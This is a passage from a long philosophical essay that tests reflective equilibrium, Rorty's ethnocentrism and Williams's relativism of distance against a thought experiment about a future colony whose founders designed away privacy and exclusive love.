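The judge should also consider what the colonists would report. Their approval is weak evidence because the founders designed it, but they can also describe their lives. Suppose one colonist says that when an old woman was dying, all thirty members of her household took turns sitting with her, and that they still repeat her jokes. Another says that when somebody moves out, a newcomer takes the bed and by evening nobody speaks of the person who left. The first report counts against the judge's conclusion and the second supports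 it. The judge should pay particular attention to the 20,000 who do not endorse the colony's way of life, because the founders did not design them to object.

To explain why the two reports seem so different, the judge needs a principle about what makes attachment valuable. One candidate is that attachment is valuable because people want it. If so, the colonists lose nothing by lacking exclusive attachments. But then removing a lonely child's wish for a friend would be as good as finding her one, and the judge is confident that it would not be.

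Perhaps, then, attachment is valuable because it means putting one person before everyone else. On that principle, the judge would condemn the colony. But it also implies that a mother's love for her first child becomes less valuable when she has a second and loves both equally, which the judge does not believe.

A third possibility is that attachment is valuable because somebody knows another person well, cares about them as an individual, and would miss them. This fits the monks, the lonely child and the mother of two. It also explains the reports, since the old woman's household missed her and the other household did not miss the person who left. The judge adopts this principle for now.

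Knowing someone well still takes time. A colonist who spends four hours a day in company and divides them equally among a million people gives each person about five seconds a year. Dividing the same hours among thirty housemates gives each about eight minutes a day. A colony without exclusive attachments can therefore still have close ones, unless it insists on equal attention for everyone.

| Judgment at the start | What counted against it | Where it ends up |
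|---|---|---|
| A life without close attachment is impoverished | Nothing decisive | Kept, with a clearer idea of closeness |
| Close attachment has to be exclusive | Monks, and the mother of two | Given up |
| The colonists' lives are impoverished | The first colonist's report | Depends on whether colonists know and miss one another |
| The objection to the colony is an objection to its way of life | The difference between a vow and a design | Partly redirected at the founders |

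The judge has changed their mind about the colony without taking a neutral standpoint, since each change came from a fact or from another value the judge held. A second judge might reasonably reach a different conclusion. They could accept everything about the monks and still think that being the most important person in someone's life is a great good, which both the monks and the colonists lack.

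### Coherent fictions

Richard Brandt objected that coherence cannot justify moral beliefs unless some of them are credible to begin with. A firm conviction may be no better than fiction, and fitting it together with other fictions would not justify it. Peter Singer added that our moral judgments probably come from discarded religions, warped views of sex, and customs that groups once needed to survive. The judge's attachment to exclusive love could plausibly have come from any of these.

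Knight replies that a belief that survives careful reflection is at least weak evidence of its own truth. No observation can settle what is right or wrong, so weak evidence may be all there is to start from. Kauppinen and Hirvelä concede more to Brandt. They doubt that coherence can create credibility from nothing, and conclude that it can only strengthen judgments that are already somewhat credible. They think it plausible that judgments made under good conditions have this initial credibility. But on this view, people with a coherent outlook may still be wrong to think their starting judgments were reliable.

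Singer proposed instead that we forget our particular judgments and begin again from principles as close to self-evident as we can find. Kauppinen and Hirvelä think this is more likely to lead to abhorrent conclusions, because without those judgments we would have no way to notice when an attractive principle goes wrong. For example, founders who found it self-evident that a world is better when more of its inhabitants' wants are satisfied could justify removing any want that was hard to satisfy.

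Williams had a different answer to worries about credibility, and Lenman endorses it. If people are working out an ethical life to share with one another, their intuitions have to be their own but need not be correct in some ultimate sense. This is a good answer for the founders, who have to decide what they can live with having done. It is less helpful to someone who wants to tell the colonists that their lives are impoverished, because the colonists' intuitions are not the judge's own and the judge will never share a life with them.

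### Coherent prejudice

R. M. Hare complained that a reflective equilibrium might only balance forces that prejudice had produced. Stephen Stich called the method's use in the theory of knowledge "cultural chauvinism". A dissertation, *Reflective Equilibrium and Theory Acceptance*, follows Daniels in arguing that the related charge of ethnocentrism applies only to narrow equilibrium. That seems too generous to wide equilibrium, because a judge can consider only the rival views they have heard of, and all of these might come from societies that value exclusive love.

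Knight's more demanding version of the method requires people to try to explain why others disagree with them and to seek out experiences that could offset the biases of their upbringing. For example, a white middle-class man might watch a film about the lives of black working-class women, even if the film contains no philosophical argument. Knight admits that some prejudices will survive even the fullest reflection, but says that no other method does better.

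There is evidence that reflection alone achieves less than one might hope. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry cites a study by Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman in which the order and wording of cases influenced professional philosophers' judgments, and neither reflection nor expertise reduced the effect. A judge who knows this can take precautions, such as reading the dissenters' complaints first one day and the contented reports first another. But nobody can guard against a bias they do not suspect. Kauppinen and Hirvelä point out that someone who prefers a job candidate out of prejudice, and sincerely believes they are unprejudiced, may have coherent beliefs.

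Millgram (2014), in *Some Uses of Reflective Equilibrium*, thinks philosophers rely on the method in too many fields. He argues that it suits the study of grammar because a language is a tool its speakers must be able to use, so a correct grammar cannot differ too much from what they find acceptable. It also suits the design of political institutions, because these need citizens' cooperation. In other fields, its users should explain why agreement with their own judgments is a sign of success. By this reasoning, if anyone's judgments had a special claim to shape the colony's institutions, it would be those of the colonists who have to live under them.

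Millgram also suggests a different use for reflective equilibrium. When all our views fit together, we could take this as a cue to look for outside critics and try out some of their views. For the judge, that might mean talking to people who have left a monastery and to people who have stayed.

### More than one equilibrium

Rawls left open whether each person can reach only one reflective equilibrium, and allowed that the result may depend on where they start and the order in which they reflect. Kauppinen and Hirvelä add that even people who start with the same judgments can reach different equilibria, because most versions of the method do not specify which belief to give up when two conflict.

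Scanlon replies that people who reach different results should retrace their steps to find where they diverged. One of them may have relied on a doubtful judgment or never considered a certain principle. Sometimes they will find no fault on either side, and Scanlon would then say that both views are justified. He regards this as pluralism, not relativism, because the claim that two views are equally justified is as objective as the claim that one is better.

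Knight describes an extreme case in which two packages of judgments, principles and background theories are each fully coherent but contradict each other, and no further evidence bears on the choice. Someone who reflects on both and accepts the first does so because they believe what it contains. Another person could follow the same procedure and accept the second. Knight concludes that coherence explains neither choice.

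The example of an ideally coherent Caligula makes this hard to accept calmly. Sharon Street's *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) takes the example from Allan Gibbard. This Caligula wants above all to make other people suffer. He has made no factual mistakes, and none of his other values conflict with this aim. Street's antirealism ties a person's reasons to their own values, so she accepts that he has reason to torture people and is not mistaken in thinking so.

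Many philosophers take this as a refutation of her view. Street answers that we are probably imagining the real Roman emperor, who was a human being and almost certainly had other values that his cruelty violated. Someone with no such values would be psychologically more like an alien than like any human tyrant. She thinks that once we imagine him in detail, it is less surprising that our reasons do not apply to him. She adds that we would still have every reason to stop him, because our reasons depend on *our* values.

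A critic can reply that this leaves out what matters most, because when we condemn torture, we usually mean that the torturer is making a mistake, not only that we have reason to lock him up. Still, Street's answer shows that we can recognise someone's outlook as coherent without having to defer to it. The colonists differ from Caligula in that nobody has suggested they harm anyone, but a judge would still need a better reason to defer to them than the coherence of their values.

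### Two sound boats

The colonists of version A can apply the method as well as we can. One of them might begin with the judgment that putting one person first slights everyone else. In an archive, the colonist reads about a mother who ran into a burning house to save her son, and is moved. This reaction conflicts with the original judgment, so the colonist looks for a principle that explains both. Perhaps care is admirable when it responds to danger or need, whoever is in danger. The colonist can then admire the mother's courage while regretting that she might not have gone in for a neighbour's child. Background facts, such as records of jealousy and divorce, lend this view some support. After hearing our best arguments for exclusive love, the colonist still regards it as a kind of unfairness.

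A present judge who has done the same work may agree with this colonist about a great deal, including that everyone should have people who know them well and would miss them. Both sets of values are sound, but the two still disagree about whether coming first with somebody is a great good or a small injustice. If they trace their steps back, as Scanlon recommends, they may find only that each began with a different judgment and that neither has found a reason to give it up.

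Wide equilibrium requires people to consider the arguments against their principles, but the colonists of version B will never consider whether the founders should have made them as they are, because the founders arranged in advance that they wouldn't. The colonists' outlook may still be highly coherent. Catherine Elgin warned that when beliefs support one another, "their mutual support may derive from a judicious disregard for contravening considerations".

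It would be a mistake to break the tie in version A by asking which outlook is *more* coherent. Lenman points out that if coherence were all that mattered, it might be sensible to turn ourselves into people we would now loathe, as long as their values fitted together better. The colonists' outlook would probably be the more coherent one, since many of us are torn between devotion to our families and fairness to strangers, and the founders removed that conflict from their descendants. If the more coherent outlook were always the better one, founders could make any design correct by removing whatever desires conflicted with it.

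The judge has a better right to rely on their values after correcting them, but the correction does not make those values superior, because the colonists of version A can correct theirs too.

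## Deciding to whom a verdict must be justified

Suppose a present-day judge, after correcting their values, writes a report advising against the colony because nobody there will ever matter most to anyone else. This may convince people who prize exclusive love, but it won't convince a colonist from version A, who regards such love as a small injustice. Whether the report is good enough depends on whom the judge has to convince.

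The American philosopher Richard Rorty (1931–2007) thought we can justify our beliefs only to people who already share enough of them, and that we have to start from our own. He called this view ethnocentrism, but did not mean contempt for foreigners by it.

### Rorty's argument

Rorty set out the view in his 1985 essay *Solidarity or Objectivity?*. He began by saying that people make sense of their lives either by telling the story of what they contributed to a community or by describing themselves as in touch with something nonhuman, such as God or the true nature of things. Realists, as Rorty used the word, think that a community's ways of justifying beliefs are good only if they lead to beliefs that correspond to reality. Rorty wanted to drop that requirement. On his account, the desire for objectivity is just the desire for as much agreement among people as possible. In a radio discussion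 published as *What Is Pragmatism?* (Rorty, Putnam and colleagues 2004), he described justification as something human beings do with one another when they answer objections to a belief and deal with the alternatives to it.

Critics called this relativism. Rorty answered that people use the word for three different views:

- Every belief is as good as every other.
- The word "true" has as many meanings as there are ways of justifying beliefs.
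- There is nothing to say about truth or rationality beyond describing how a particular society, ours, justifies its beliefs.

He thought the claim that all beliefs are equally good refutes itself, and the claim that "true" has many meanings is merely eccentric. He accepted only the view about our own ways of justifying beliefs. He did not think this view should be called "relativism", because it is not a theory that truth is relative to anything.

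So Rorty did not have to say that the colonists' opinion of exclusive love is as good as ours. In *Hilary Putnam and the Relativist Menace* (Rorty 1998), he wholeheartedly agreed with the philosopher Hilary Putnam that our view of the world always reflects our interests and values, but that we are still committed to regarding some interests and values as better than others.

Rorty also held that when another culture suggests an unfamiliar belief, we test it by trying to weave it together with beliefs we already have. Some philosophers compare cultures to rival geometries, which nobody can reconcile because they start from contradictory axioms, but Rorty replied that cultures have no axioms. The colonists' belief that putting one person first slights everyone else, for example, fits easily with what we think about a manager who hires a nephew or a teacher with a favourite pupil, but badly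 with what we think about a husband at his wife's deathbed. A judge might therefore accept the belief for offices and schools and reject it for marriages.

Rorty admitted that this procedure favours the beliefs we start with. He wrote that in practice we have to privilege our own group, even though we have no noncircular justification for doing so. In his view, we can only compare societies that practise toleration and free inquiry with societies that do not, and suggest that nobody who had experienced both would prefer to do without them. He likened this to Churchill's defence of democracy as the worst form of government except for all the others. The comparison is circular because the words used to praise liberal societies come from those societies.

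It works poorly for the colony. A colonist could live among us for ten years and never want a door that closes, and a judge who moved to the colony would keep wanting one. Each would have experienced both ways of life, but only with the wants they started with.

The political philosopher Michael Sandel asked, "If one's convictions are only relatively valid, why stand for them unflinchingly?" In *The Contingency of Community*, an essay for the London Review of Books, Rorty answered that "only relatively valid" implies a contrast with convictions that anyone could be brought to accept, and that hardly any interesting convictions are like that. The standpoint reply relies on the same thought to argue that a judge should not be disqualified for failing a condition that nobody could meet.

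Rorty used Neurath's boat to explain why some proposals do not deserve a hearing. A revolutionary might say that nobody can make a seaworthy boat from our planks, and that we should abandon ship. Rorty thought we can understand this suggestion but cannot take it seriously as a guide to action. Neurath had used the image against a different group, people who wanted to start from perfect materials. Rorty's version explains why the crew will stay aboard, but the revolutionary could still be right about the planks.

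### Whether the colonists belong to "us"

For Rorty, to be ethnocentric is to divide humanity into the people to whom one must justify one's beliefs and everybody else. One's *ethnos* consists of those who share enough of one's beliefs to make fruitful conversation possible, whatever their ancestry or nationality. Rorty thought that everybody is ethnocentric in this sense when they actually argue, and he wanted to extend "us" as far as possible.

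In the radio discussion he went further, saying that someone who can justify a belief to all comers, past, present and future, in free discussion and with as much evidence as possible, need not also worry about whether it corresponds to reality. Taken literally, "all comers" includes the future colonists.

The colonists of version A belong to our ethnos on either account. They share our arithmetic, our dislike of suffering and our habit of asking for reasons, and they differ from us in two wants. A judge who advises against their way of life ought to have reasons to offer them. Since they do not exist yet, the judge can only imagine their objections and leave written answers they could later read.

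Version B is a harder case. A colonist there could talk sensibly with us about medicine, or about whether a cook had treated a neighbour unfairly. If we brought up the founders' choice, the colonist would listen politely and then return to talking about the cook. Rorty's definition classifies people by whether we share enough beliefs with them for fruitful conversation, but that depends on the topic.

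Rorty's definition is a poor account of the people to whom we owe reasons, though it is plausible as an account of the people we *can* convince. If the judge owed a justification only where conversation is fruitful, nobody would owe the colonists of version B a justification for how the founders made them. The founders would have removed their own duty to explain themselves by removing their descendants' curiosity. But parents who somehow raised a child never to ask about an adoption would still owe the child the truth about it.

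Rorty's wish to extend "us" raises a related problem. Founders could easily extend it by creating a million people who agree with them. He wanted agreement to be unforced, so he would not have counted this as a success. But then how people came to agree matters more than how many of them agree.

### Where "us" ends

The anthropologist Clifford Geertz thought Rorty drew the line around "us" in the wrong place. In a lecture, *The Uses of Diversity* (Geertz 1985), he criticized Rorty along with the French anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss, who had argued that cultures need a certain deafness to one another's values to stay creative. Rorty had written that a society might find loyalty to itself "loyalty enough", and that a group gets its dignity partly by comparing itself with worse groups.

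Geertz complained that ethnocentrism keeps us from finding out where we stand and from changing our minds. He did not object that it commits us to our own commitments, since we are committed to those anyway, just as we are to having our own headaches. Borrowing a phrase from Bernard Williams, he said that both writers treat other ways of life as alternatives *to* us and forget that they might be alternatives *for* us. He also denied that people divide neatly into a "we" who understand one another and a "they" who are a mystery, since he thought strangeness begins with the next person.

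Geertz's example was a case another anthropologist had told him about. A government medical programme in the southwestern United States had very few kidney machines, and its doctors allocated places by severity of need and order of application. One patient, an American Indian, refused to stop drinking or even to drink less, although the treatment required strict discipline. The doctors thought others in the queue would make better use of the machine, but they could not bring themselves to take him off it. He kept all his appointments, went on drinking, and died several years later. Geertz did not say whose values should have prevailed. He was depressed that neither side could imagine what it was like to be the other, and so neither learned anything about itself.

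Rorty replied in *On ethnocentrism* that Geertz had described how we treat people we consider hopelessly mad or wicked, and that everyone treats somebody that way. Liberal societies pride themselves on making this group smaller. He also found the story of the kidney machine less depressing than Geertz did, because fair rules had kept the patient alive even though his doctors would have preferred someone else, and nobody had needed to understand him. In Rorty's view, anthropologists and novelists bring overlooked people to a society's attention, and its institutions can then treat them like everybody else.

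Rorty is persuasive about the patient, who needed the machine more than sympathy. But his answer depends on the patient having a queue to join. Geertz's advice is more useful to people planning a colony, because its future inhabitants have no such queue, and their interests will count only if somebody imagines them well.

He would probably have disliked the example, since he complained that philosophers had grown too fond of science fiction. A judge can take the complaint as practical advice and talk to people alive now who sleep better in a dormitory than alone, or who feel trapped by being someone's favourite. The judge would learn more about the colony from them than from further thought about the year 2500, and might find that he or she likes dormitories too.

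### Justifying a change to one's earlier selves

Rorty declined to abandon ship, which he associated with people who hope to become entirely new beings and would rather be converted than persuaded. His own community, the secular liberal intellectuals of the modern West, wants instead to be able to explain any change of view afterward and to justify itself to its earlier selves.

A judge can make a test from this, though Rorty did not present it as one. People pass if they can give reasons they would have recognized as reasons for the change before they made it.

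Our own society could give up exclusive love over two hundred years. A few people would publish records of what jealousy does to families. Others would set up communal households, answer their critics, and abandon the households that made children unhappy. Each generation could explain to the one before it why it went a little further. People would end up living just as the colonists do, and they would pass the test. A man who woke from a vision loving everyone equally would fail it if all he could say about his earlier self was that he had been blind. The founders of the colony reach the same way of life in one generation by redesign. No colonist ever changed their mind, because none had ever held the old view. Like the comparison with monks, the test counts against the founders' choice but not against how the colonists live.

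The case of version A's colonists, who study the founders' choice and decide to keep it, is less clear. Rorty's phrase about explaining a change afterwards suggests that good reasons would be enough even if they had nothing to do with how the change happened. If so, the colonists could pass the test two centuries later by writing a convincing defence of the founders' choice.

A dispute with Putnam led Rorty to a stricter version. Rorty had said that a reform is an improvement if it comes to seem better to us. Putnam objected that if a neo-fascist movement won, its supporters would also come to think that things had improved. Rorty answered that "us" has to mean people whom we can recognize as better versions of ourselves. They must have reached their different beliefs by what we would now call persuasion, not force. Otherwise, we would think of them as our replacements. By this test, the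 redesign fails in both versions of the colony, whatever anyone writes about it later. The decision to keep it in version A could still pass, since the colonists argued about it, although the founders had chosen the wants they argued from. In version B nobody makes such a decision.

A judge who applied the test strictly would have to fail every upbringing along with the founders' redesign, because children do not acquire their first values by persuasion. The judge could reply that parents usually leave a child able to question what they taught, but would then also have to excuse much of what the founders did in version A.

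Rorty complicated his own position in *The Contingency of Community* by arguing that the distinction between reasons and other causes of belief becomes less useful when people adopt a new vocabulary. A striking metaphor can change how a generation thinks without any argument. Some of the moral changes we are proudest of may have happened partly this way, and they would pass only on the lenient version.

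Rorty also denied that this preference for persuasion is part of human nature. He called it just "the way we live now". The colonists of version B do not live that way, so they would not regard it as a criticism if a judge pointed out that they cannot justify themselves to their ancestors. Asked in the radio discussion how we decide what counts as progress, Rorty said that the human race has only its own sense of its development to go on. The colonists would have such a sense too, and might be proud of how far their medicine and cooking had come since the founding.

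### Agreement that could still be wrong

In the same discussion, the philosopher James Conant said that we should be able to make sense of an entire community being wrong. He reads George Orwell's *1984* as an attempt to imagine people for whom truth is only agreement with certain peers and being right about the past is only agreement with the present records. The host, Gretchen Helfrich, pointed out that Rorty had required free discussion, which Orwell's characters do not have. Conant then asked whether conditions are ideal when everyone can speak and change their mind, or only when people are also trying to get something right.

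Version B suggests that Conant was right to ask. The colony has no censorship, its archives are open, every colonist may say whatever they like, and 98 percent approve. The conditions are free, but nobody will look at the available evidence.

Putnam had raised a similar worry in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981). He agreed with Rorty that we can improve our ideas of rationality and morality only from within a tradition. But he argued that when we call two views different conceptions *of rationality*, we already assume an ideal that both might fall short of. Rorty saw no need for such an ideal. He thought that saying we are moving in the right direction only means that we can look back and tell our history as a story of progress. Putnam later explained that he had never imagined conditions in which people could settle every question at once.

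*Kand and Putnam*, a paper on Putnam's realism, also lists his principle that whether a statement is warranted does not depend on whether most of one's cultural peers would say it is. By this principle, the 20,000 colonists who do not endorse their way of life may be right before they have convinced anybody. Rorty could encourage them to keep arguing, but he would find it harder to say what they would be right about in the meantime.

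Rorty was in much the same position. A Russian article, Dzhokhadze's *Rorty's Socio-Ethnocentrism* (2020), points out that the overwhelming majority of Rorty's community does not share his rejection of the idea that beliefs represent reality. If the community's agreement is what justifies a belief, Rorty's view is unjustified. He could answer that he was proposing a new way of talking and hoped to persuade people to adopt it. That is a fair answer, but it requires him to think that a minority can have the better arguments before it has persuaded the majority.

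John McDowell made the general point in *Towards Rehabilitating Objectivity* (2000). If a physicist says that nobody has yet achieved cold fusion in a laboratory, colleagues may let the claim pass, but what makes it correct is that nobody has achieved cold fusion. McDowell thought we could see this without a view from outside human practices, because physicists already distinguish, as part of their own practice, between satisfying their colleagues and getting the physics right.

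Rorty usually responded that the distinction between truth and justification makes no difference to what inquirers do. A physicist who wants to know whether a claim is true does the same experiments as one who wants to know whether it is justified. Rorty's *Universalist Grandeur, Romantic Depth, Pragmatist Cunning* traces the opposing view to Plato's conviction that something beyond humanity sets a standard we must respect. Rorty held that we can correct a human practice only by suggesting an alternative one.

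For most of science this may be right, because somebody usually does suggest an alternative. In version B nobody will, so a colonist who cares only about answering objections has nothing left to do. But the lack of objections doesn't show that life without exclusive attachments is good, and a colonist who wants to know whether it is would still have to investigate.

Values are a harder case than cold fusion, because it is unclear what in the world would make a verdict on exclusive love correct. But many of the judge's claims are factual. The colonists either miss someone who moves out or they don't, and the judge's friends cannot settle that by agreeing. According to First Things' *Rorty, the disappointed realist*, Putnam thought that even solidarity depends on this kind of realism. We cannot stand with people if we regard their thoughts and experiences only as useful things for us to believe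 in. A judge who claims to speak for the colonists could easily invent colonists who agree with the judge.

### Reasons that do not belong to a community

Thomas Nagel objected to the idea that justification ends with what a community accepts. In *The Last Word* (1997), he argued that it ends in principles of logic, arithmetic, science and ethics that are valid from any point of view and that anyone with enough intelligence ought to be able to recognize. He disliked the habit of deriding claims as "expressions of a parochial perspective" because he thought people use it to avoid arguing that the claim is mistaken and that something else is right.

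Nagel's main argument is about trying to look at our own thinking from outside. The *Review of Thomas Nagel, The Last Word* explains that this means treating our thoughts as products of biology, psychology or politics. Nagel replied that we cannot criticize some uses of reason without relying on others. Suppose somebody says that logic is only a Western custom and offers historical evidence. They expect us to see that the conclusion follows from the evidence, so they rely on logic while dismissing it.

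This argument is strong when applied to logic. If the founders had engineered colonists to believe that 7 + 5 = 13, the colonists' agreement would not help them when they counted beds. The argument is weaker when applied to exclusive love, because we can doubt whether exclusive love is valuable without relying on it. Nagel argued that doubts about an ethical conviction are themselves ethical questions, but that only means the judge must answer them by ethical reasoning, and a careful colonist may still disagree.

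Nagel does give the judge a reason to address the report to the colonists. If a reason is a reason for anyone, and not only for people who already agree, the judge can't stop once the neighbours are convinced. The judge also has to consider how the reason would look to somebody who has never wanted a door. This takes more work, but it probably protects better against complacency than Rorty's hope that "us" will keep growing.

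### A starting point is not a standard

Rorty's critics can accept almost all of the standpoint reply, because it is about evaluators having to start from their own values. It does not imply that a verdict is correct when people who share those values agree on it, just as Neurath's sailors, who have to repair their boat while aboard, can all agree that a plank is sound and be wrong.

Putnam made the same distinction with an example from the American pragmatist William James. Suppose James throws some beans on a table. He may sort them by weight, size or colour, or number them and pick out the multiples of seven. His interests decide which description he gives, but the description must also fit the beans. Similarly, people who care about privacy will ask how much time a colonist spends alone, which colonists might never think to ask. The judge's values explain why the judge asks but don't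 affect the answer, which might be eleven minutes a day.

A realist about value goes further and says that whether a life with eleven minutes of solitude is good does not depend on our agreement either. Such a realist can start where Rorty starts, test unfamiliar beliefs by seeing how they fit with familiar ones, and admit that there is no neutral place to begin. The realist denies only that success consists in getting one's own community to agree. But the realist must then answer Street's question of how evolved creatures could have found such truths.

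A judge can separate the starting point from the standard without being a realist. Even on the antirealist view that a person's reasons depend on their reflective equilibrium, a whole community could agree on something that none of its members would accept after enough reflection.

The two views differ on what the judge should do once everyone who reads the finished report approves of it. On Rorty's view, the judge has met every objection anyone has raised and may stop there until somebody raises a new one. A judge who does not treat agreement as the standard has a reason to look for more objections, starting with those of the people who will have to live in the colony.

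## Deciding whether a distant future can be judged at all

A judge who looks for the colonists' objections assumes that people today can judge such a distant society. The English philosopher Bernard Williams (1929–2003) questioned this. In *Relativism and Reflection* (1985), a chapter of his book *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy*, he argued that words such as "good" and "wrong" may be out of place when applied to a whole way of life that is remote enough from our own. He ended the chapter with advice about the future that applies directly to anyone who could shape the values of people centuries ahead.

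### Why meeting another culture does not silence judgment

Relativists try to explain away a conflict between two views. The Greek thinker Protagoras did this with sensations. He held that if I find the wind cold and you find it warm, then it is cold for me and warm for you, and we have nothing to argue about.

Williams thought this approach fails in ethics. Suppose visitors from a society without human sacrifice meet people who practise it. The visitors may describe the ritual very differently from those who perform it, but they can see that somebody is deliberately killing a captive, and their horror involves no misunderstanding. Nor do they discover that their word "wrong" only meant "wrong among us". Williams also rejected the idea that a relativist should be equally well disposed to everyone's ethical beliefs, because that is a rule of universal toleration and so not relativist.

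This much agrees with the standpoint reply, since people who meet another culture react with the values they already have. But Williams found it incredible that learning how much ethical outlooks vary, and why, should leave our own ethical thought unchanged. He thought it a possible but remarkably inadequate response to keep saying that we are right and everyone else is wrong. He looked for a better one by asking how far the other outlook is from ours.

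### Real and notional confrontations

For Williams, an outlook is a *real option* for a group if they already hold it, or if they could adopt it and live by it in their actual circumstances without losing touch with reality or deceiving themselves on a large scale. Two outlooks are in *real confrontation* when both are real options for some group. The confrontation is *notional* when people know about both outlooks but at least one is not a real option for them.

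The life of a medieval samurai is not a real option for anyone now. A few enthusiasts could learn to use a samurai's swords, but they could not bring back the society in which samurai had a role. An option can also exist in only one direction. Members of surviving traditional societies can take up some version of modern technological life, but we cannot take up theirs, however much some of us would like to.

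We can sometimes judge an outlook even when our confrontation with it is notional. Chemists once explained burning as the release of a substance called phlogiston. Nobody could work as a convinced phlogiston theorist in a modern university, so our confrontation with the theory is notional, but we still say that it is false. It conflicts with a great deal that we know, which is why it is not a real option. The samurai's way of life, by contrast, is unavailable because the society it depended on no longer exists.

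The *relativism of distance* is the view that ethical appraisal no longer applies when our confrontation with another outlook is only notional. On this view, we don't judge the samurai's outlook to be bad, or to be right for the samurai, because we make no ethical appraisal of it.

Williams applied this to whole outlooks, not to single practices. We can still call one samurai brave and another cruel, but we then consider them apart from the practices they lived by, and often fail to see them realistically. Williams complained that many stories about past or exotic societies are fantasies that have little to do with how anyone lived. He added in a note that such fantasies had turned to extraterrestrials, with very poor results, because extraterrestrials can offer no resistance to them. The same is true of the inhabitants of an invented colony, and a judge should remember this whenever they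 seem to behave just as the argument requires.

### Whether the colony is a real option for us

Although the colony is centuries away, its way of life seems less remote from us than a samurai's. A samurai needs a feudal society, while a life without doors needs little more than a building and some people who like it. Our own wishes are the main thing keeping us from living that way. If a drug could remove our wishes for privacy and exclusive attachments, would the colony's outlook become a real option for us?

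Williams allowed that something might become possible for people if their situation changed, but he did not discuss changing the people themselves. If every such change counts, people could come to have almost any set of wants, so almost no future would be distant in this sense. If none counts, the colony is a real option only for people who already like living that way or could learn to.

The philosopher Miranda Fricker, in *The Relativism of Blame and Williams' Relativism of Distance* (2010), explains that converts must also be able to make sense of their decision afterwards. Suppose a woman is convinced by the colonists' case against exclusive love but cannot stop being jealous. She takes the drug so that she can live by what she now believes, and she can later explain why, so the colony's outlook was a real option for her. A man who wakes up altered because somebody put the drug in his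 tea can explain only what happened to him, so the drug alone did not make that outlook a real option for him.

The woman could not join version B in this way, because she would have to decide to lose all curiosity about that very decision. As Williams noted, people can set out to reflect less, but they cannot consciously keep at it, and if they succeed they will have forgotten that they tried. Version B is therefore further from us than version A. This is awkward for the view that distance suspends judgment, because founders could then put their colony beyond our criticism by cutting their descendants off more completely from our way of thinking.

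Version A also has an odd consequence. Its colonists can study the founders' choice and reverse it, so both ways of life may be real options for *them*. They could then properly judge our locked doors to be bad, while those of us who could never join them would have to withhold judgment on their dormitories.

### Whether the possibility of joining should matter

Fricker argues that Williams was wrong about which societies are beyond our judgment. A group of us could not live as the Victorians did, denying women the vote and hiding our ankles for shame, so his test would exclude even the Victorians, although he meant to exclude only more distant societies. It would also exclude a present-day Yemeni village, because Western liberals could not authentically live by its outlook, yet Williams held that all confrontations between present-day cultures are real. More fundamentally, she sees no reason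 why we should have to be able to join a society before we may judge it. She thinks we need instead to understand what its people did and what it meant to them.

Fricker suspects that Williams's real objection was to moralizing about the dead, which he compared to being Kant at the court of King Arthur, disapproving of the injustices. She thinks we can avoid this by withholding blame. Her example is a schoolmaster who caned boys a few decades ago, took no pleasure in it, and shared the general belief that it was proper discipline. We may say that he assaulted children, but we should not blame him if, given when he lived, he was not in a position to see it that way. Fricker suggests that we feel a kind of disappointment in him instead.

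Her proposal works well for the colony. The colonists of version B cannot ask why they are as they are, so nobody should blame them for not asking. A judge may still think they are missing something. The founders have no such excuse, because they had to understand the question to remove it.

Heysse (2010), in *Bernard Williams on the History of Ethical Views and Practices*, also doubts that we should distinguish real from notional confrontations by whether we could go over to the other outlook. Our confrontation with a living culture is real because we have to share a planet with it, whether or not we could join. Heysse objects more broadly that the relativism of distance depends on an implausible view of history, in which we must set our ethical convictions aside while we study the past. He also mentions that Jack Meiland and Susan Mendus have asked why we should suspend judgment on a past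 society when Williams agrees that we must judge the same arrangements if they survive into the present. The same question applies to the future. If the founders opened their colony next year on a nearby island, we would have to form a view of it, and its bedrooms would be no different from those of a colony five centuries away.

Fricker gives a more sympathetic reading in a later lecture, *A Humanistic Discipline* (2020), arguing that Williams's view depends little on conversion after all. It depends on whether we could have a conversation with the other culture, real or imagined, that might lead us to adjust our own values. Without that possibility, appraising the culture is only grading it. This would explain why Williams treated distant villages differently from distant centuries, since we are already working out how to live alongside the villages. It also makes version A much less distant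 from us, because its colonists have a serious case against exclusive love, and somebody who heard it might start treating lonely acquaintances better.

Geraldine Ng offers another reading, which Queloz describes in a review of *Ethics Beyond the Limits* (2023). She holds that an outlook becomes a real option when we have an informed understanding of it and genuinely care about it. Her example is the hero of Jim Jarmusch's film *Ghost Dog*, who lives by a samurai code in modern America. On this reading, a judge could reduce the distance by learning more about communal life, but it is harder to gain such an understanding of people who do not exist. Gray (2024), in *Distance Relativism and the Limits of Moral Assessment*, defends Williams by reinterpreting what he meant by an "outlook", and concludes that Fricker's criticisms are not insurmountable.

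The view seems to match how many people think. Gaitán and Viciana (2018), in *Relativism of Distance*, connect it with psychological research finding that ordinary people are often relativists about distant times and places. But people may be lenient towards the distant past simply because their opinion of it has no consequences.

Their opinion of the colony matters because somebody may have to decide whether to found one, whereas it is too late to decide whether there should have been samurai. If appraisal is meant to help us decide what to do, as Fricker's later reading suggests, then it has a purpose here. Judging a society that we are thinking of creating may be urgent even if that society is remote in time.

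### Why justice may be an exception

Williams thought that justice might escape the relativism of distance. We can call a whole society just or unjust while looking at it realistically and without asking whether anyone was to blame. Past societies had ideas of justice from which ours descend, so it is not a mistake to ask whether those societies were just. In a note, Williams partly withdrew the claim, made in a 1974 paper, that relativism was the correct standpoint for distant outlooks.

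Williams's most useful point is about the stories past societies told to justify their hierarchies, such as that God had ordained them. We no longer believe these stories, but that alone does not show that the hierarchies were unjust. Williams also asks, borrowing from critical theory, the tradition of social criticism that began in Frankfurt, whether people accepted the story only because of the power it was supposed to justify. If they did, their acceptance does not help justify the hierarchy.

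This question applies well to version B, where the founders' power produced both the way of life and the colonists' failure to question it. A judge can therefore ask whether the founders treated their descendants unjustly, even if the judge declines to say whether a life without privacy is good.

Fricker thinks the exception concedes too much. Many of our other moral concepts also have ancestors in the past, so if that is why we may ask whether a distant society was unjust, we should also be able to ask whether it was cruel. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler had already criticized the book's treatment of justice in 1987, in a long review that Heysse cites. The critics seem to be right that the exception is hard to limit, because it is hard to see why a judge who may call the founders unjust may not also call them callous.

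It can also be hard to decide whose outlook counts as a society's outlook. In *Styles of Moral Relativism* (2013), Fricker discusses a story that some samurai tested their swords before battle by trying to cut through a random passer-by with one blow. The philosophers Mary Midgley and Michele Moody-Adams doubted that this was ever simply acceptable in medieval Japan, because the passers-by are unlikely to have approved. A relativist who defers to "the culture" may therefore be deferring only to the samurai.

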